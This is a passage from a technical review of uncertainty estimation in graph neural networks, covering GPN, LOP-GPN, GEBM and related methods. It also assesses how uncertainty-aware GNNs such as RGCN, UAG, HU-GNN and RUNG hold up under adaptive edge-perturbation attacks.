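The Graph Posterior Network (GPN), introduced by Stadler and colleagues in 2021, gives each node a Dirichlet distribution, a distribution over probability vectors. The distribution has one positive parameter $\alpha_c$ per class, which works like a count of examples seen. The predicted probability of class $c$ is $\alpha_c/\alpha_0$, where $\alpha_0$ is the sum of the counts. Counts of (3, 3) and (300, 300) both give each class a probability of 0.5, but (300, 300) represents far more evidence. GPN therefore uses $-\alpha_0$ as its epistemic uncertainty and the entropy of the predicted probabilities as its aleatoric uncertainty.

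The model starts with each node's features and ignores the edges. A neural network turns the features of node $u$ into a short vector $z_u$. For each class, a normalizing flow, which is a network that learns a probability density, then estimates how common such vectors are in that class. Multiplying the density by the class's share $p(c)$ and a fixed "certainty budget" $N$ gives the node's feature counts:

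$$\beta_c^{(u)} = N\,p(z_u \mid c)\,p(c)$$

A density must integrate to one, so raising it near the training data lowers it elsewhere. A node with strange features therefore gets counts near zero.

Personalised PageRank then spreads the counts over the graph. Imagine a random walk that starts at node $v$, follows a random edge at each step, and jumps back to $v$ with a fixed probability such as 0.1. The weight $\pi_{vu}$ is the share of its time that the walk spends at node $u$. The final counts of node $v$ are

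$$\alpha_c^{(v)} = 1 + \sum_u \pi_{vu}\,\beta_c^{(u)}$$

where the 1 is a prior count for each class.

Stadler and colleagues designed the model around three axioms for homophilic graphs:

1. Without neighbours, a node's prediction depends only on its own features, and features less like the training data give higher uncertainty.
2. If a node's own features make it more epistemically certain, its neighbours become more epistemically certain too.
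3. A node has higher aleatoric uncertainty if its neighbours do, or if their predictions conflict more.

They prove a version of each axiom. For the first, they show that as a node's features are multiplied by an ever larger number, its feature counts almost always go to zero, and a node without neighbours returns to the prior. The second follows from the sum, since more evidence at a neighbour raises the total. For the third, they show that the entropy of the combined prediction is never below a weighted average of the entropies of the predictions it combines. With two classes, that entropy also rises as a neighbour's support for the leading class falls, until the classes tie.

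These proofs cover extreme features and conflicting neighbours, but not false edges to ordinary nodes. The second axiom may help an attacker, who could make a target look more certain by linking it to well-understood members of another class.

### What the counts detect

Researchers usually test epistemic uncertainty with out-of-distribution detection, checking whether nodes unlike the training data get higher uncertainty than normal ones. The usual score, AUC-ROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen unusual node gets a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen normal one, so guessing scores 50%.

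In one test, Stadler and colleagues left some classes out of training and checked whether the model recognised nodes from those classes as unfamiliar. GPN's epistemic uncertainty scored 86.3% on CoraML, 92.0% on Amazon Photos and 74.8% on OGB-arXiv, compared with 81.0%, 76.6% and 62.2% without the PageRank step. Nodes of a missing class tend to link to one another, so pooling their low counts makes them easier to recognise.

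Another test replaced the features of individual nodes with Gaussian noise. GPN's feature counts detected these nodes perfectly on CoraML, but the detection score fell to 56.5% after the PageRank step because normal neighbours supplied the missing evidence. The same step helped GPN classify 81.5% of the noisy CoraML nodes correctly, while no other model in the main comparison exceeded 21%. GPN also lost less than 5% of its accuracy when 80% of all nodes had noisy features.

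As with precision weighting, this robustness comes from giving unreliable nodes little influence, so it does not protect against an attacker who uses ordinary nodes. When Stadler and colleagues changed edges at random, aleatoric uncertainty rose, but GPN's average epistemic uncertainty stayed constant.

### The running example with counts

Suppose the target and its two original neighbours each contribute 4 counts to class A, and the attacker's two nodes each contribute 6 to class B. Bayes' rule adds the counts from independent observations of the same quantity. With a prior of 1 per class, the target has counts of (13, 1) before the attack and (13, 13) after it. The classes tie, but the total evidence rises from 14 to 26, so epistemic uncertainty falls.

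PageRank weights add up to one, so GPN averages the feature counts. With equal weights, the target goes from (5, 1) to (3.4, 3.4), and the total rises only from 6 to 6.8. Averaging prevents evidence from growing just because a node has more neighbours. The total still rises here because the attacker's nodes have more evidence than the honest ones.

### Which uncertainty should register an attack

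GPN treats a conflict between neighbours as aleatoric. In *Linear Opinion Pooling for Uncertainty Quantification on Graphs*, Damke and Hüllermeier (2024) argue that whether more data would resolve the conflict depends on how the graph grows. An atom in a molecule has a limited number of bonds, so a larger dataset brings it no new neighbours, whereas a paper in a citation network can keep gaining citations. In a standard model of such networks, a node's expected number of links doubles when the graph becomes four times as large. If most new neighbours belong to the node's own class, they eventually outnumber the conflicting ones, so the uncertainty was epistemic.

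Their argument fits a false edge reasonably well, because more genuine links or a check of whether the edge is real would resolve the conflict. It fails if the attacker can add edges as fast as the graph grows. A system that uses GPN and sends only epistemically uncertain nodes to a reviewer could miss the attack in the running example. Total uncertainty, the entropy of the averaged prediction, rises whether the conflict is classed as epistemic or aleatoric, but it also rises for honest nodes that are ambiguous.

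### Keeping opinions separate

Damke and Hüllermeier's alternative, LOP-GPN, uses linear opinion pooling, a method from decision analysis for combining experts' judgements. If $Q_u$ is node $u$'s own distribution, the pooled distribution is a mixture:

$$Q_v = \sum_u \pi_{vu}\,Q_u$$

*CUQ-GNN* (Damke and Hüllermeier, 2024) shows that GPN's averaging of counts is log-linear pooling, which multiplies the nodes' distributions, each raised to the power of its weight. The product favours probabilities that are plausible under all the distributions, whereas a mixture keeps a separate peak for each one.

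Gaussian messages show the difference clearly. The variance of a mixture is

$$\sum_j w_j v_j + \sum_j w_j(\mu_j-\mu)^2$$

where $\mu$ is the mixture's mean. The second sum measures disagreement, which the rule for adding independent Gaussians leaves out. In the running example, the messages are +2 three times and −6 twice, each with variance 1. An equal mixture has mean −1.2 and variance 1 + 15.36, or 16.36.

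| Way of combining the messages | Variance before attack | Variance after attack |
|---|---|---|
| Average of independent Gaussians | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| Log-linear pool | 1 | 1 |
| Mixture | 1 | 16.36 |

Counts show the same contrast. The next table splits total uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic parts using the entropy decomposition, with natural logarithms and equal weights. Before the attack, both models give class A a probability of 0.83.

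| Model | Aleatoric, before → after | Epistemic, before → after | Probability of A after attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPN | 0.38 → 0.62 | 0.07 → 0.07 | 0.50 |
| LOP-GPN | 0.38 → 0.36 | 0.07 → 0.33 | 0.55 |

The attack raises total uncertainty in both models, but the increase appears as a different type of uncertainty in each. In both, the increase shrinks if the attacker keeps adding false edges. With 20 false edges, each model predicts B with a probability of about 0.8, and total uncertainty drops from 0.69 to about 0.5, close to its value of 0.45 before the attack.

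The entropy measure also has a weakness, because it gives a node with no evidence beyond the prior an epistemic uncertainty of 0.19, less than the attacked node's 0.33 under LOP-GPN. Accuracy should rise as a model rejects its most uncertain predictions, but when Damke and Hüllermeier ranked nodes by this measure, accuracy dropped at high rejection rates on three of six graphs. They suspect that the low score for nodes without evidence is the cause. With other measures, LOP-GPN matched or beat GPN at almost all rejection rates.

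LOP-GPN's results on left-out classes were less consistent. On CoraML, its aleatoric uncertainty scored 88.5%, while its entropy-based epistemic uncertainty scored 45.2%, worse than guessing. When some CoraML nodes had noisy features, LOP-GPN kept 81.7% accuracy, compared with 17.9% for GPN. This gap may be misleading, because GPN was far more robust to noise in the original GPN paper's tests. GPN's accuracy was also identical under two different edge weightings, which suggests that it was giving nearly every node the same class.

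LOP-GPN takes more computing resources to run than GPN. It needs the PageRank weights themselves, not just their product with the counts, so it discards small weights on large graphs.

#### Learning how to pool

CUQ-GNN learns the pooling rule from data. It first runs an ordinary graph convolution, then estimates the class densities from the mixed representations. In the running example, the mixed value is −1.2. If class A's training nodes cluster around +2 and class B's around −6, few training nodes lie near −1.2, so both densities are low and epistemic uncertainty rises. More false edges would move the value closer to −6, where the model would again have plenty of evidence, this time for class B.

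This flexibility does not guarantee better results. GPN scored best most often on left-out classes, while a CUQ-GNN with PageRank-style convolution did best most often at detecting noisy nodes. But this CUQ-GNN's accuracy on CoraML's normal nodes fell to 26.9% in the noise test, probably because the convolution mixes noise into their representations before the density model can discount it.

#### The 2026 comparison

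The software paper *probly* (Hofman, Damke and colleagues, 2026) compares GPN and LOP-GPN on one small synthetic graph. LOP-GPN assigned high epistemic uncertainty to nodes near the boundaries between clusters, and all its errors fell in those regions. GPN spread its uncertainty more evenly and gave high values to most of one cluster. The comparison illustrates how the methods differ, but it includes no scores and no attack, and LOP-GPN's designers co-wrote the paper.

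The same paper gives a reason to distrust the underlying approach. On ImageNet, a large image dataset, the Posterior Network, on which GPN is based, was among the worst methods at detecting unfamiliar images and did worse than an ordinary single model at choosing which predictions to reject. One suspected cause is the training loss. Its main term is smallest when the Dirichlet distribution shrinks to a single point, with no epistemic uncertainty left, and only a second term keeps the distribution spread out. The size of the counts therefore depends partly on the strength of that second term.

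### Uncertain weights and uncertain edges

Bayesian methods treat the network's weights as unknown and average the predictions over many plausible values. Some also treat the observed graph as one draw from a family of random graphs. With $S$ samples of the weights $W_s$ and the graph $A_s$, the prediction is

$$p(y) \approx \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} p(y \mid W_s, A_s)$$

Some methods make several predictions and use the disagreement between them to measure epistemic uncertainty. A Bayesian GCN draws each weight from a learned Gaussian. Monte Carlo dropout switches off random parts of one trained network at prediction time, and DropEdge removes random edges. An ensemble trains several networks separately.

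If only the weights vary, every sample receives the same false edges, and the samples may all predict the wrong class. Varying the edges can show how much a prediction depends on them. Suppose the model in the running example drops each edge with probability 0.5. Before the attack, every sample gives A a probability of 0.88, so epistemic uncertainty is zero. After the attack, a quarter of the samples contain neither false edge and still predict A. The average probability of B is 0.59, compared with 0.77 without dropping, and epistemic uncertainty rises to 0.21.

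In their 2024 survey, Wang and colleagues rate both Bayesian models and ensembles as needing a lot of computation for training and prediction. An ensemble of ten models needs ten training runs, while dropout needs one training run but many predictions per node. Wang and colleagues also note that a meaningful prior distribution over graphs is hard to choose, and that Bayesian GNNs typically do not model uncertainty caused by a shift in the data.

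Another option is to add noise during message passing. *Hypergraph Neural Stochastic Diffusion* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) does this for hypergraphs, in which one edge can join more than two nodes. The method runs the noisy process several times and uses the spread of the results as the measure of uncertainty. Changing a single hyperedge alters the information reaching all its members, so the strength of the noise depends on the surrounding nodes.

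### Energy

Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Adding 5 to every logit changes nothing, although large logits may indicate that a node resembles the training data. Energy retains this information:

$$E = -\log\sum_c e^{z_c}$$

With logits of 2, 1 and 0, the energy is −2.4. Adding 5 to each logit lowers the energy to −7.4, which counts as less epistemic uncertainty.

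Energy is unreliable far from the training data, where logits can grow without limit. In the noise test by Stadler and colleagues, an energy-based GCN scored 0.3% on CoraML, meaning it ranked the noisy nodes as more familiar than the normal ones almost every time. Fuchsgruber, Wollschläger and Günnemann (2024), in *Energy-based Epistemic Uncertainty for Graph Neural Networks*, point out that GNNs can still be underconfident on ordinary data, because the overconfidence appears only far from the training data. Their method, GEBM, adds a penalty that grows as a node's representation moves away from the Gaussian cluster of each class. They prove that the resulting uncertainty keeps rising with distance.

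GEBM computes energies from each node's features alone and then combines three scores. The independent energy ignores the edges. The local energy averages each class's score over the neighbourhood before combining the classes, so contradictory neighbours cancel out and uncertainty rises. The group energy combines the classes first and then averages, so it detects unfamiliar clusters but misses disagreement between neighbours.

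In the running example, suppose the honest messages have logits of 1 for A and −1 for B, and the attacker's have −3 for A and 3 for B. If we leave out the penalty and use equal weights, the attack raises the local energy from −1.13 to −0.86. But it lowers the group energy from −1.13 to −1.88, because the attacker's nodes are confident. GEBM's combined score falls slightly, from −0.03 to −0.11, so the attacked node looks no more uncertain than before.

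#### Results on constructed shifts

Fuchsgruber and colleagues removed the unusual nodes and their edges during training and then tested whether each method's epistemic uncertainty detected them. These are the AUC-ROC scores on CoraML:

| Method | Left-out classes | Gaussian noise in features | Nodes with low homophily |
|---|---|---|---|
| DropEdge | 73.0% | 57.8% | 54.5% |
| Ensemble | 73.9% | 52.7% | 68.5% |
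| GPN | 88.1% | 55.5% | 51.5% |
| Plain energy | 89.9% | 25.7% | 71.2% |
| GEBM | 91.6% | 86.4% | 76.7% |

GEBM had the best average rank on every dataset and needs no extra training. But its advantage on left-out classes is small, because the entropy of the GCN's ordinary predictions already scored 89.7%.

Of these, low-homophily nodes are the most like attacked nodes, because many of their neighbours belong to other classes. GPN's epistemic score detects them at near chance, while its aleatoric score reaches 66.9%, as the count calculation would suggest. In a separate comparison of GEBM's parts, the local energy alone detected them better than the full combination (79.8% against 73.1%).

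None of these is a natural shift. Left-out classes come closest, since a new type of user might join a social network, but the researchers still chose which classes to remove. Detecting unfamiliar nodes is also a different task from detecting errors. Stadler et al. and Fuchsgruber et al. both found that aleatoric uncertainty was better at identifying misclassified nodes, so a high score in the table does not mean a method flags wrong answers.

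### Graphs where neighbours usually differ

GPN and GEBM both smooth uncertainty over edges, which makes sense when neighbours are alike. Fuchsgruber, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Heterophilic Graphs Through the Lens of Information Theory*, studied what happens when they are not. In an ordinary neural network, each layer can only lose information about the label. In a GNN, each layer also brings in nodes one step farther away:

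$$I(Y;Z^{(i+1)}) = I(Y;Z^{(i)}) - \text{net loss} + \text{gain from new nodes}$$

Here $I(Y;Z^{(i)})$ is the information that the representation at layer $i$ carries about the label. The net loss can be negative, because neighbours may restore information that the node had lost. The possible gain is small unless the new nodes differ from the nearer ones. On a heterophilic graph, each layer may therefore contain information that the others lack.

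Their method, JLDE, joins a node's representations from all layers into one long vector and measures its distance to the nearest training vectors. It works on an already trained model and requires a single pass. The scores for detecting left-out classes show how much the smoothing methods depend on homophily:

| Method | Roman-empire | Amazon Ratings | CoraML |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPN | 64.0% | 51.5% | 81.9% |
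| GEBM | 53.6% | 49.9% | 81.4% |
| Plain energy | 72.5% | 48.9% | 76.0% |
| Ensemble of ten | 76.2% | 57.9% | 81.4% |
| JLDE | 76.9% | 61.2% | 80.8% |

Roman-empire and Amazon Ratings are heterophilic. On Roman-empire, JLDE beats the ensemble by less than one point, but JLDE doesn't require training ten models. Its lead was larger when noise resembling the real features replaced the features of some Roman-empire nodes, where JLDE scored 93.8% and the ensemble 78.2%. On Squirrel and Chameleon, two other heterophilic graphs, GEBM ranked about as well as JLDE.

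Comparing layers jointly might also expose a false edge on a homophilic graph, if the target node's early representation resembles one class and its later representation another. Such a mismatch is normal on a heterophilic graph, so the same edge would be harder to detect there. Fuchsgruber and colleagues tested left-out classes and altered features, but not adversarial edges.

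## Accuracy of uncertainty-aware models under attack

An attacker who adds edges can connect the target to ordinary nodes, so a model that detects unfamiliar data may still mislabel the target. Several models therefore use uncertainty to weight each message. The papers that introduced them report higher accuracy under attack than a GCN. Two later studies used attacks tailored to RGCN, the best known of these models, and found that it had almost no advantage over a GCN. Neither study attacked the newer models.

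### RGCN under attacks planned without it

Zhu and colleagues compared RGCN with a GCN and a GAT on Cora, Citeseer and PubMed, using 20 labels per class. Without an attack, the three models had similar accuracy. On Cora, it was 82.8% for RGCN, 81.5% for the GCN and 83.0% for the GAT. RGCN had 16 hidden values for the means and 16 for the variances, and the GCN had 32 in total, so differences between these two models can't be due to a larger hidden layer.

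They then tried three kinds of attack. The first added random edges before training, equal to between 10% and 100% of the edges already in the graph. RL-S2V, which uses reinforcement learning to choose its changes, altered edges at target nodes after training. Nettack altered edges before training, either at the target node or only at other nodes. RGCN was more accurate than the two models it was compared with in all these settings. The GAT, the most accurate model on the clean Cora and Citeseer graphs, quickly lost accuracy as random edges were added.

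None of these attacks was designed against RGCN. Random edges do not depend on any model, and Nettack chooses its changes using a simplified GCN. Zhu and colleagues ran RL-S2V with its default settings and describe no version aimed at RGCN. They generated the changes before testing the models on them, so the attacker could not respond to RGCN's variances. They count it as an advantage that RGCN uses no information about the attack, but they tested it only on attacks that were not adapted to it.

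The experiments also provide little evidence about the nodes that are easiest to attack, because both targeted attacks were limited to test nodes with more than ten edges. These nodes were chosen partly because they tend to be more valuable, but the average paper in Cora has only four edges. The results for direct Nettack attacks stop at five changes because every model's accuracy was too low beyond that point. Five false edges are a minority at a node with more than ten genuine ones, but they would outnumber the genuine edges of a typical paper.

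### UAG and the diversity of neighbours

Feng, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty-aware Attention Graph Neural Network for Defending Adversarial Attacks*, argued that RGCN ignores uncertainty about the model's weights and about the structure of the graph. Their model, UAG, estimates both for every node. It estimates the first from the variance of a GCN's predictions under Monte Carlo dropout, and the second by predicting the node's diversity, the number of different labels among the nodes within two steps. Attackers tend to link nodes of different classes, which raises this number. Accuracy usually fell as diversity rose, on both clean and attacked graphs.

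A separate GCN then classifies the nodes. It multiplies each message between nodes u and v by

$$\min(a_u, a_v), \qquad a_u = e^{-\zeta U_u}$$

where $U_u$ is the uncertainty of node u, and ζ is a positive number that depends on how widely uncertainty varies over the graph. One uncertain node at either end is enough to weaken an edge. The full version computes a weight from each kind of uncertainty and uses the smaller one.

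This rule may protect an attacked node's neighbours better than the node itself. In the running example, the two false edges lower the attacked node's mean to −1.2. If that node is more uncertain than its four neighbours, the minimum gives the same weight to every message it receives, including its own. A weight of 0.5 halves the mean to −0.6, so the model still predicts class B, with confidence 0.65 instead of 0.77. To recover the correct label, the model would have to give the false messages less than half the weight of the others. The neighbours benefit because they receive less from the attacked node.

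Feng and colleagues tested UAG on the same three citation graphs against random edges, DICE and Metattack, using 10% of the nodes for training. DICE deletes edges within classes and adds edges between them, while Metattack is a poisoning attack that estimates how changes to the graph would affect training. They report that UAG was more accurate than the GCN, the GAT and RGCN under all three attacks. The version with both kinds of uncertainty usually did better than versions with only one. RGCN was clearly more accurate than the GCN under random edges on Cora and Citeseer, but it lost much of its accuracy under DICE.

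DICE was a favourable test for UAG because it raises diversity, the quantity that UAG's data uncertainty measures. An attacker who knew how diversity is calculated might avoid raising it. Diversity counts classes rather than neighbours, so once a node has one class B paper within two steps, adding more class B papers leaves the count unchanged unless they also bring papers of other classes within that distance.

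The results against Metattack may also be too favourable. UAG learns to predict diversity from the labelled nodes of the clean graph, but a defender who receives an already poisoned graph has no clean copy to learn from.

### HU-GNN and its "adaptive" attacks

A more recent model, HU-GNN, computes uncertainty for single nodes, for groups of nodes and for the whole graph. Choi, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Uncertainty-Aware Graph Neural Network*, designed it so that a node with confusing neighbours can rely more on its group. The model learns the groups during training. For a single node with $n_i$ neighbours, the uncertainty is

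$$u_i = f\Bigl(\frac{1}{n_i}\sum_{j}\|h_i-h_j\|^2\Bigr)$$

where the sum runs over the neighbours and $f$ is a learned function with values between 0 and 1. Unlike RGCN's first-layer variance, this quantity can respond to a false edge. In the running example, the average squared difference between the target and its neighbours rises from 0 to 32.

HU-GNN then multiplies each neighbour's attention weight by $e^{-u_j}$, where j is the sender. Since $u_j$ lies between 0 and 1, this multiplier lies between 0.37 and 1, so it can reduce one neighbour's weight relative to another's by a factor of at most 2.7. In the running example, the largest possible reduction in the false neighbours' weights still leaves the average of the four neighbours at −0.15, on the side of class B.

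Another part of the model could do more to protect the label. Before the nonlinear function, HU-GNN combines the node's own representation $h$ with the neighbours' weighted average $l$ as follows:

$$h + p\,l + (1-p)(h-l)$$

Here p is the cosine similarity between $h$ and $l$. When each message is a single number, p is 1 if $h$ and $l$ have the same sign and −1 if they have opposite signs. With equal weights for all four neighbours, $l$ is −2 after the attack, and the formula gives 2 + 2 + 8 = 12, which strongly favours class A. In this simplified case, the model keeps the correct label without using uncertainty.

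Choi and colleagues report accuracies on Cora for GNNGuard, UnGSL and RUNG. GNNGuard removes edges between nodes with dissimilar representations. UnGSL gives each node one confidence score and weakens edges from neighbours with low scores. RUNG uses no uncertainty but discounts edges between nodes whose representations differ a lot.

| Model | No attack | Metattack on 5% of edges | Noise in the features | 20% of edges rewired |
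|---|---|---|---|---|
| HU-GNN | 84.9% | 80.6% | 79.2% | 81.9% |
| UnGSL | 83.6% | 78.0% | 77.3% | 79.5% |
| RUNG | 84.1% | 75.5% | 77.0% | 78.3% |
| GNNGuard | 83.9% | 74.3% | 76.2% | 77.8% |
| GCN | 81.5% | 55.3% | 72.3% | 69.5% |

HU-GNN lost 4.3 points of accuracy under Metattack, while the GCN lost 26.2. Choi and colleagues say their results show resilience to adaptive attacks, but they describe no attack that takes HU-GNN's uncertainty or groups into account. Mujkanovic and colleagues point out that Metattack normally plans its changes on a simplified GCN, so HU-GNN's 80.6% is best read as its accuracy under a transfer attack.

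The HU-GNN paper gives two accuracies for GNNGuard on Cora under crafted edges, 77.6% in the text and 74.3% in the table. The difference is larger than the gap between HU-GNN and UnGSL.

### Attacks designed for each defence

For their study of adaptive attacks, Mujkanovic and colleagues sorted 49 published defences into categories. Before running any experiments, they chose seven to attack, usually the most cited in each category. They chose RGCN to represent the probabilistic methods for weighting edges, which also include UAG. Their survey also lists UM-GNN, an uncertainty-matching network designed to resist poisoning, but they attacked neither UM-GNN nor UAG.

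Mujkanovic and colleagues assumed an attacker who knew the model, its weights, the data and the defence. They ran several attacks against each defence on Cora-ML and Citeseer and kept the most damaging result at each attack budget. They tuned most of the defences so that poor settings would not make them look weak, and tuned the GCN in the same way. Tuning alone made the GCN substantially more robust. Zhu and colleagues, by contrast, had trained their GCN with its default optimisation settings.

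The score for global attacks was the area between the model's accuracy, plotted against the attacker's budget, and the accuracy of a perceptron that ignores the edges, up to the budget at which the perceptron becomes the better model. It was rescaled so that 0 means no better than the perceptron and 1 means perfect accuracy. The score for local attacks was the whole area under the model's accuracy curve.

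On average, the defences' measured robustness was 40% lower under adaptive attacks than under attacks planned on an ordinary GCN. This does not mean that accuracy fell by 40 points. Under global attacks, almost half of the defences did worse than the tuned GCN, and most of the others were about as robust.

An ordinary gradient attack works on RGCN because nothing in the model's design blocks gradients through the means, the variances and the weights that depend on them. Mujkanovic and colleagues made only one adjustment, increasing a small constant in the model to keep the calculation stable during poisoning attacks that trace an edge's effect through all of training. By comparison, they needed about three days to get a first working attack on SVD-GCN, which simplifies the adjacency matrix before training.

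The scores below are for global attacks on Cora-ML, and higher values mean more robustness. ProGNN is a defence that learns a cleaned-up version of the graph.

| Attack planned on | GCN, evasion | RGCN, evasion | GCN, poisoning | RGCN, poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| RGCN | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| ProGNN | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.10 | 0.12 |

RGCN appears more robust than the GCN under evasion attacks planned on the GCN, scoring 0.28 against 0.21. The order reverses when the attacks are planned on RGCN, which then scores 0.22 against the GCN's 0.26. Much of RGCN's apparent advantage therefore comes from testing it with attacks planned on a different model. When the attacks are planned on the model being tested, the scores differ by only 0.01, with RGCN ahead for evasion and the GCN ahead for poisoning.

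The attacks on RGCN and the GCN also made similar changes. In the strongest local attacks, deletions made up about 3% of the changes against RGCN and 2% against the GCN, compared with 14% against GNNGuard and 17% against Soft-Median-GDC, which replaces the average of the messages with an approximate median. Attackers had to adapt to GNNGuard and Soft-Median-GDC, but apparently had little need to adapt to RGCN's variances.

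These scores are only upper bounds on robustness. Mujkanovic and colleagues expect the bound to be tighter for the GCN, because many researchers have developed attacks specifically for it. A better attack on RGCN could therefore lower its score below the GCN's.

### RGCN's accuracy against an informed attacker

*Robust Graph Neural Networks via Unbiased Aggregation* (Hou, Feng and colleagues, 2023) reports exact accuracies for RGCN under adaptive evasion attacks. Hou and colleagues followed Mujkanovic and colleagues' data splits and tuning procedure, and planned each attack directly on the model under test. The table shows the share of target nodes in Cora-ML that each model classified correctly. The budget is the number of edges the attacker may change, as a percentage of the target's edges.

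| Budget | GCN | RGCN | RUNG | Perceptron without edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 82.7% | 84.6% | 84.0% | 72.6% |
| 20% | 40.7% | 46.0% | 75.3% | 72.6% |
| 50% | 12.0% | 18.0% | 72.7% | 72.6% |
| 100% | 2.7% | 6.0% | 70.7% | 72.6% |
| 150% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 69.3% | 72.6% |
| 200% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 69.3% | 72.6% |

RGCN stayed three to six points ahead of the GCN at budgets up to 100%. It was already almost two points ahead before the attack, and at a budget of 20% each model's results varied by about ten points between splits, so the lead may be partly chance. The pattern was similar on Citeseer, where RGCN scored 46.7% and the GCN 44.7% at a budget of 20%, and 10.0% and 6.7% at 100%. Even if the lead is real, it has little practical value, because RGCN misclassified more than half the targets at the smallest budget, and a perceptron that ignores the edges would have classified far more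 of them correctly.

Under global attacks, RGCN was slightly less accurate than the GCN at every budget on both Cora-ML and Citeseer, although the differences on Citeseer were mostly below one point. On Cora-ML, RGCN reached 69.1% accuracy and the GCN 69.6% with 10% of the edges changed. With 40% changed, RGCN reached 46.1% and the GCN 48.4%.

### A defence that judges edges instead of nodes

RUNG, the model that Hou and colleagues propose, did far better than RGCN without estimating any uncertainty. It first computes a representation from each node's own features and then mixes in the neighbours over ten layers. The weight of an edge in each layer depends on the distance $y$ between the representations at its two ends, after scaling by their link counts:

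$$\max\Bigl(0,\; \frac{1}{y}-\frac{1}{\gamma}\Bigr)$$

An edge has no influence once the distance between its two nodes reaches the threshold γ. In the running example, the target is at distance 8 from both false neighbours. If we ignore the scaling, any threshold up to 8 removes both false edges, and the target keeps its label. RGCN has no comparable step, because its weights depend only on the sender.

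Cutting an edge completely protects the model better at large budgets than only reducing its weight. Hou and colleagues tested a version with the weight $1/y$, which shrinks with distance but never reaches zero. The smaller weight exactly offsets the larger distance, so a false edge has the same influence on the target however far away its other end is, and ten false edges can have ten times the influence of one. This version classified 53.3% of the Cora-ML targets correctly at a budget of 100% but only 14.0% at 200%, whereas RUNG's accuracy barely declined. Several earlier defences, including Soft-Median-GDC, use a similar principle, and Hou and colleagues argue that this is why they fail at large budgets.

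Adaptive attacks on RUNG linked nodes with more similar representations, which did less damage. But at budgets of 50% and above, RUNG is about as accurate as the perceptron or slightly less accurate, so it seems to get little benefit from the graph under heavy attack. It outperforms the perceptron mainly when the attack is weak or absent and it can still use the edges.

RUNG's designers also carried out these attacks, so a test by other researchers would be more convincing. HU-GNN beat RUNG by five points under Metattack, but that comparison doesn't provide such a test because neither model faced an attack tailored to it.

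### Does the uncertainty itself help?

Even against attackers with limited knowledge, a gain in accuracy does not necessarily come from estimating uncertainty. RGCN adds random noise during training, and UAG reduces the influence of neighbours in general. Either change could improve accuracy without a meaningful estimate of uncertainty.

Zhu and colleagues tested RGCN with and without its variance-based weights on Cora, adding random edges up to half the number of genuine ones. The model was more accurate with the weights, and the gap widened as the number of added edges grew. Both versions used Gaussian representations and random noise, so the test doesn't measure what those contribute. Zhu and colleagues report no such comparison under Nettack.

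In the most informative experiment on UAG, Feng and colleagues ignored uncertainty and gave all edges the same fixed weight. Lower weights preserved more accuracy under attack, because reducing the influence of a node's neighbours limits the harm an attacker can do through them, even without estimates of which neighbours are unreliable. UAG's own edge weights also moved towards zero as the number of random edges grew, so some of its advantage over RGCN may come from giving neighbours less weight overall. Measuring how much the uncertainty estimates for individual nodes add would require comparing UAG with the best fixed weight on the same attacked graphs.

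Choi and colleagues removed HU-GNN's group level and global level in turn, and accuracy on Cora fell by 2.5 and 1.8 points, respectively. They did this only on clean graphs, and they did not test a version that keeps all three levels but drops the uncertainty. They did compare HU-GNN with UnGSL, which uses a single confidence score, and with DiffPool, which uses groups but no uncertainty, but those models differ from HU-GNN in many other ways.

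Noise alone may contribute more to robustness than learned variances do. Hou and colleagues' comparison includes NoisyGNN, which adds random noise to a GNN's representations and doesn't estimate uncertainty. At an attack budget of 100% on Cora-ML, NoisyGNN classified 36.1% of the targets correctly, compared with 6.0% for RGCN. Random noise can make gradients less reliable for the attacker, so an attack that averages over many draws of the noise might reduce NoisyGNN's accuracy.

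A more direct test would keep a trained model unchanged and shuffle the uncertainty values among the nodes. If accuracy under attack stayed the same, the model's robustness would not depend on which nodes were assigned high uncertainty. None of the papers on RGCN, UAG and HU-GNN reports such an experiment.

### How extreme confidence can make a model look robust

A model can also appear robust because an attack fails for technical reasons. Gradient attacks estimate how much each possible change would raise a loss and favour those with the largest effect. If the loss is almost flat, the attack may find nothing useful even though harmful changes exist. Mujkanovic and colleagues recall that researchers broke seven of nine defences for image classifiers that relied on some kind of unhelpful gradient.

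Extreme confidence can cause this problem. Suppose there are two classes and the true class leads by a logit difference of $s$. The cross-entropy loss is $\log(1+e^{-s})$, and its slope has the size

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{s}}$$

At a lead of 2, the slope is 0.12. If the model multiplies all its logits by 10, the confidence rises from 0.88 to almost 1, and the slope with respect to the original lead falls to about 0.00000002. This scaling doesn't change the predicted labels on any graph, so the same two false edges still flip the node in the running example. But an attack that takes steps in proportion to the slope would now take extremely small ones.

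The same loss misdirects global attacks even when confidence is moderate. Its slope is 0.88 for a node that the model already misclassifies with a lead of −2, more than seven times the slope for a node with a lead of +2. An attacker who follows this loss therefore uses much of the budget on nodes that are already misclassified, and the model's accuracy looks better than it would under an attack that used the budget well.

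Mujkanovic and colleagues avoided much of this by choosing other losses. For single targets, they used the logit margin, which has the same slope at every level of confidence. For global attacks, they often used a version that flattens out at large margins in both directions, so that the attack stops using changes on nodes it has already flipped. That version could still fail on a model with extremely large logits. A tester can guard against this by dividing the logits by a temperature during the attack, which restores the slope without changing any predicted label.

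Another safeguard is to test with an attack that uses no gradients. For local attacks, Mujkanovic and colleagues also used a simple search that, at each step, tried every possible single change near the target and kept the most harmful one. This search was often the strongest local attack, which suggests that testing with gradient attacks alone would have overstated robustness.

Neither Mujkanovic and colleagues nor Hou and colleagues varied a GNN's confidence to measure how much false robustness it creates. GNNs tend to be underconfident on citation graphs, so severe saturation is probably less common there than in image classifiers, though it could still occur after long training or in a model whose training rewards certainty. Saturation does not explain the results for RGCN, because direct gradient attacks succeeded against that model.

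The newer models contain steps that could hinder a simple gradient attack for other reasons. HU-GNN assigns each node to a single group, a step that has no useful gradient unless it is replaced with a smooth approximation. UAG's estimate of model uncertainty depends on random dropout. If a standard gradient attack failed on either model, that would be weak evidence of robustness unless attacks using smooth approximations, repeated dropout samples and gradient-free search also failed.

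### Attackers with limited knowledge

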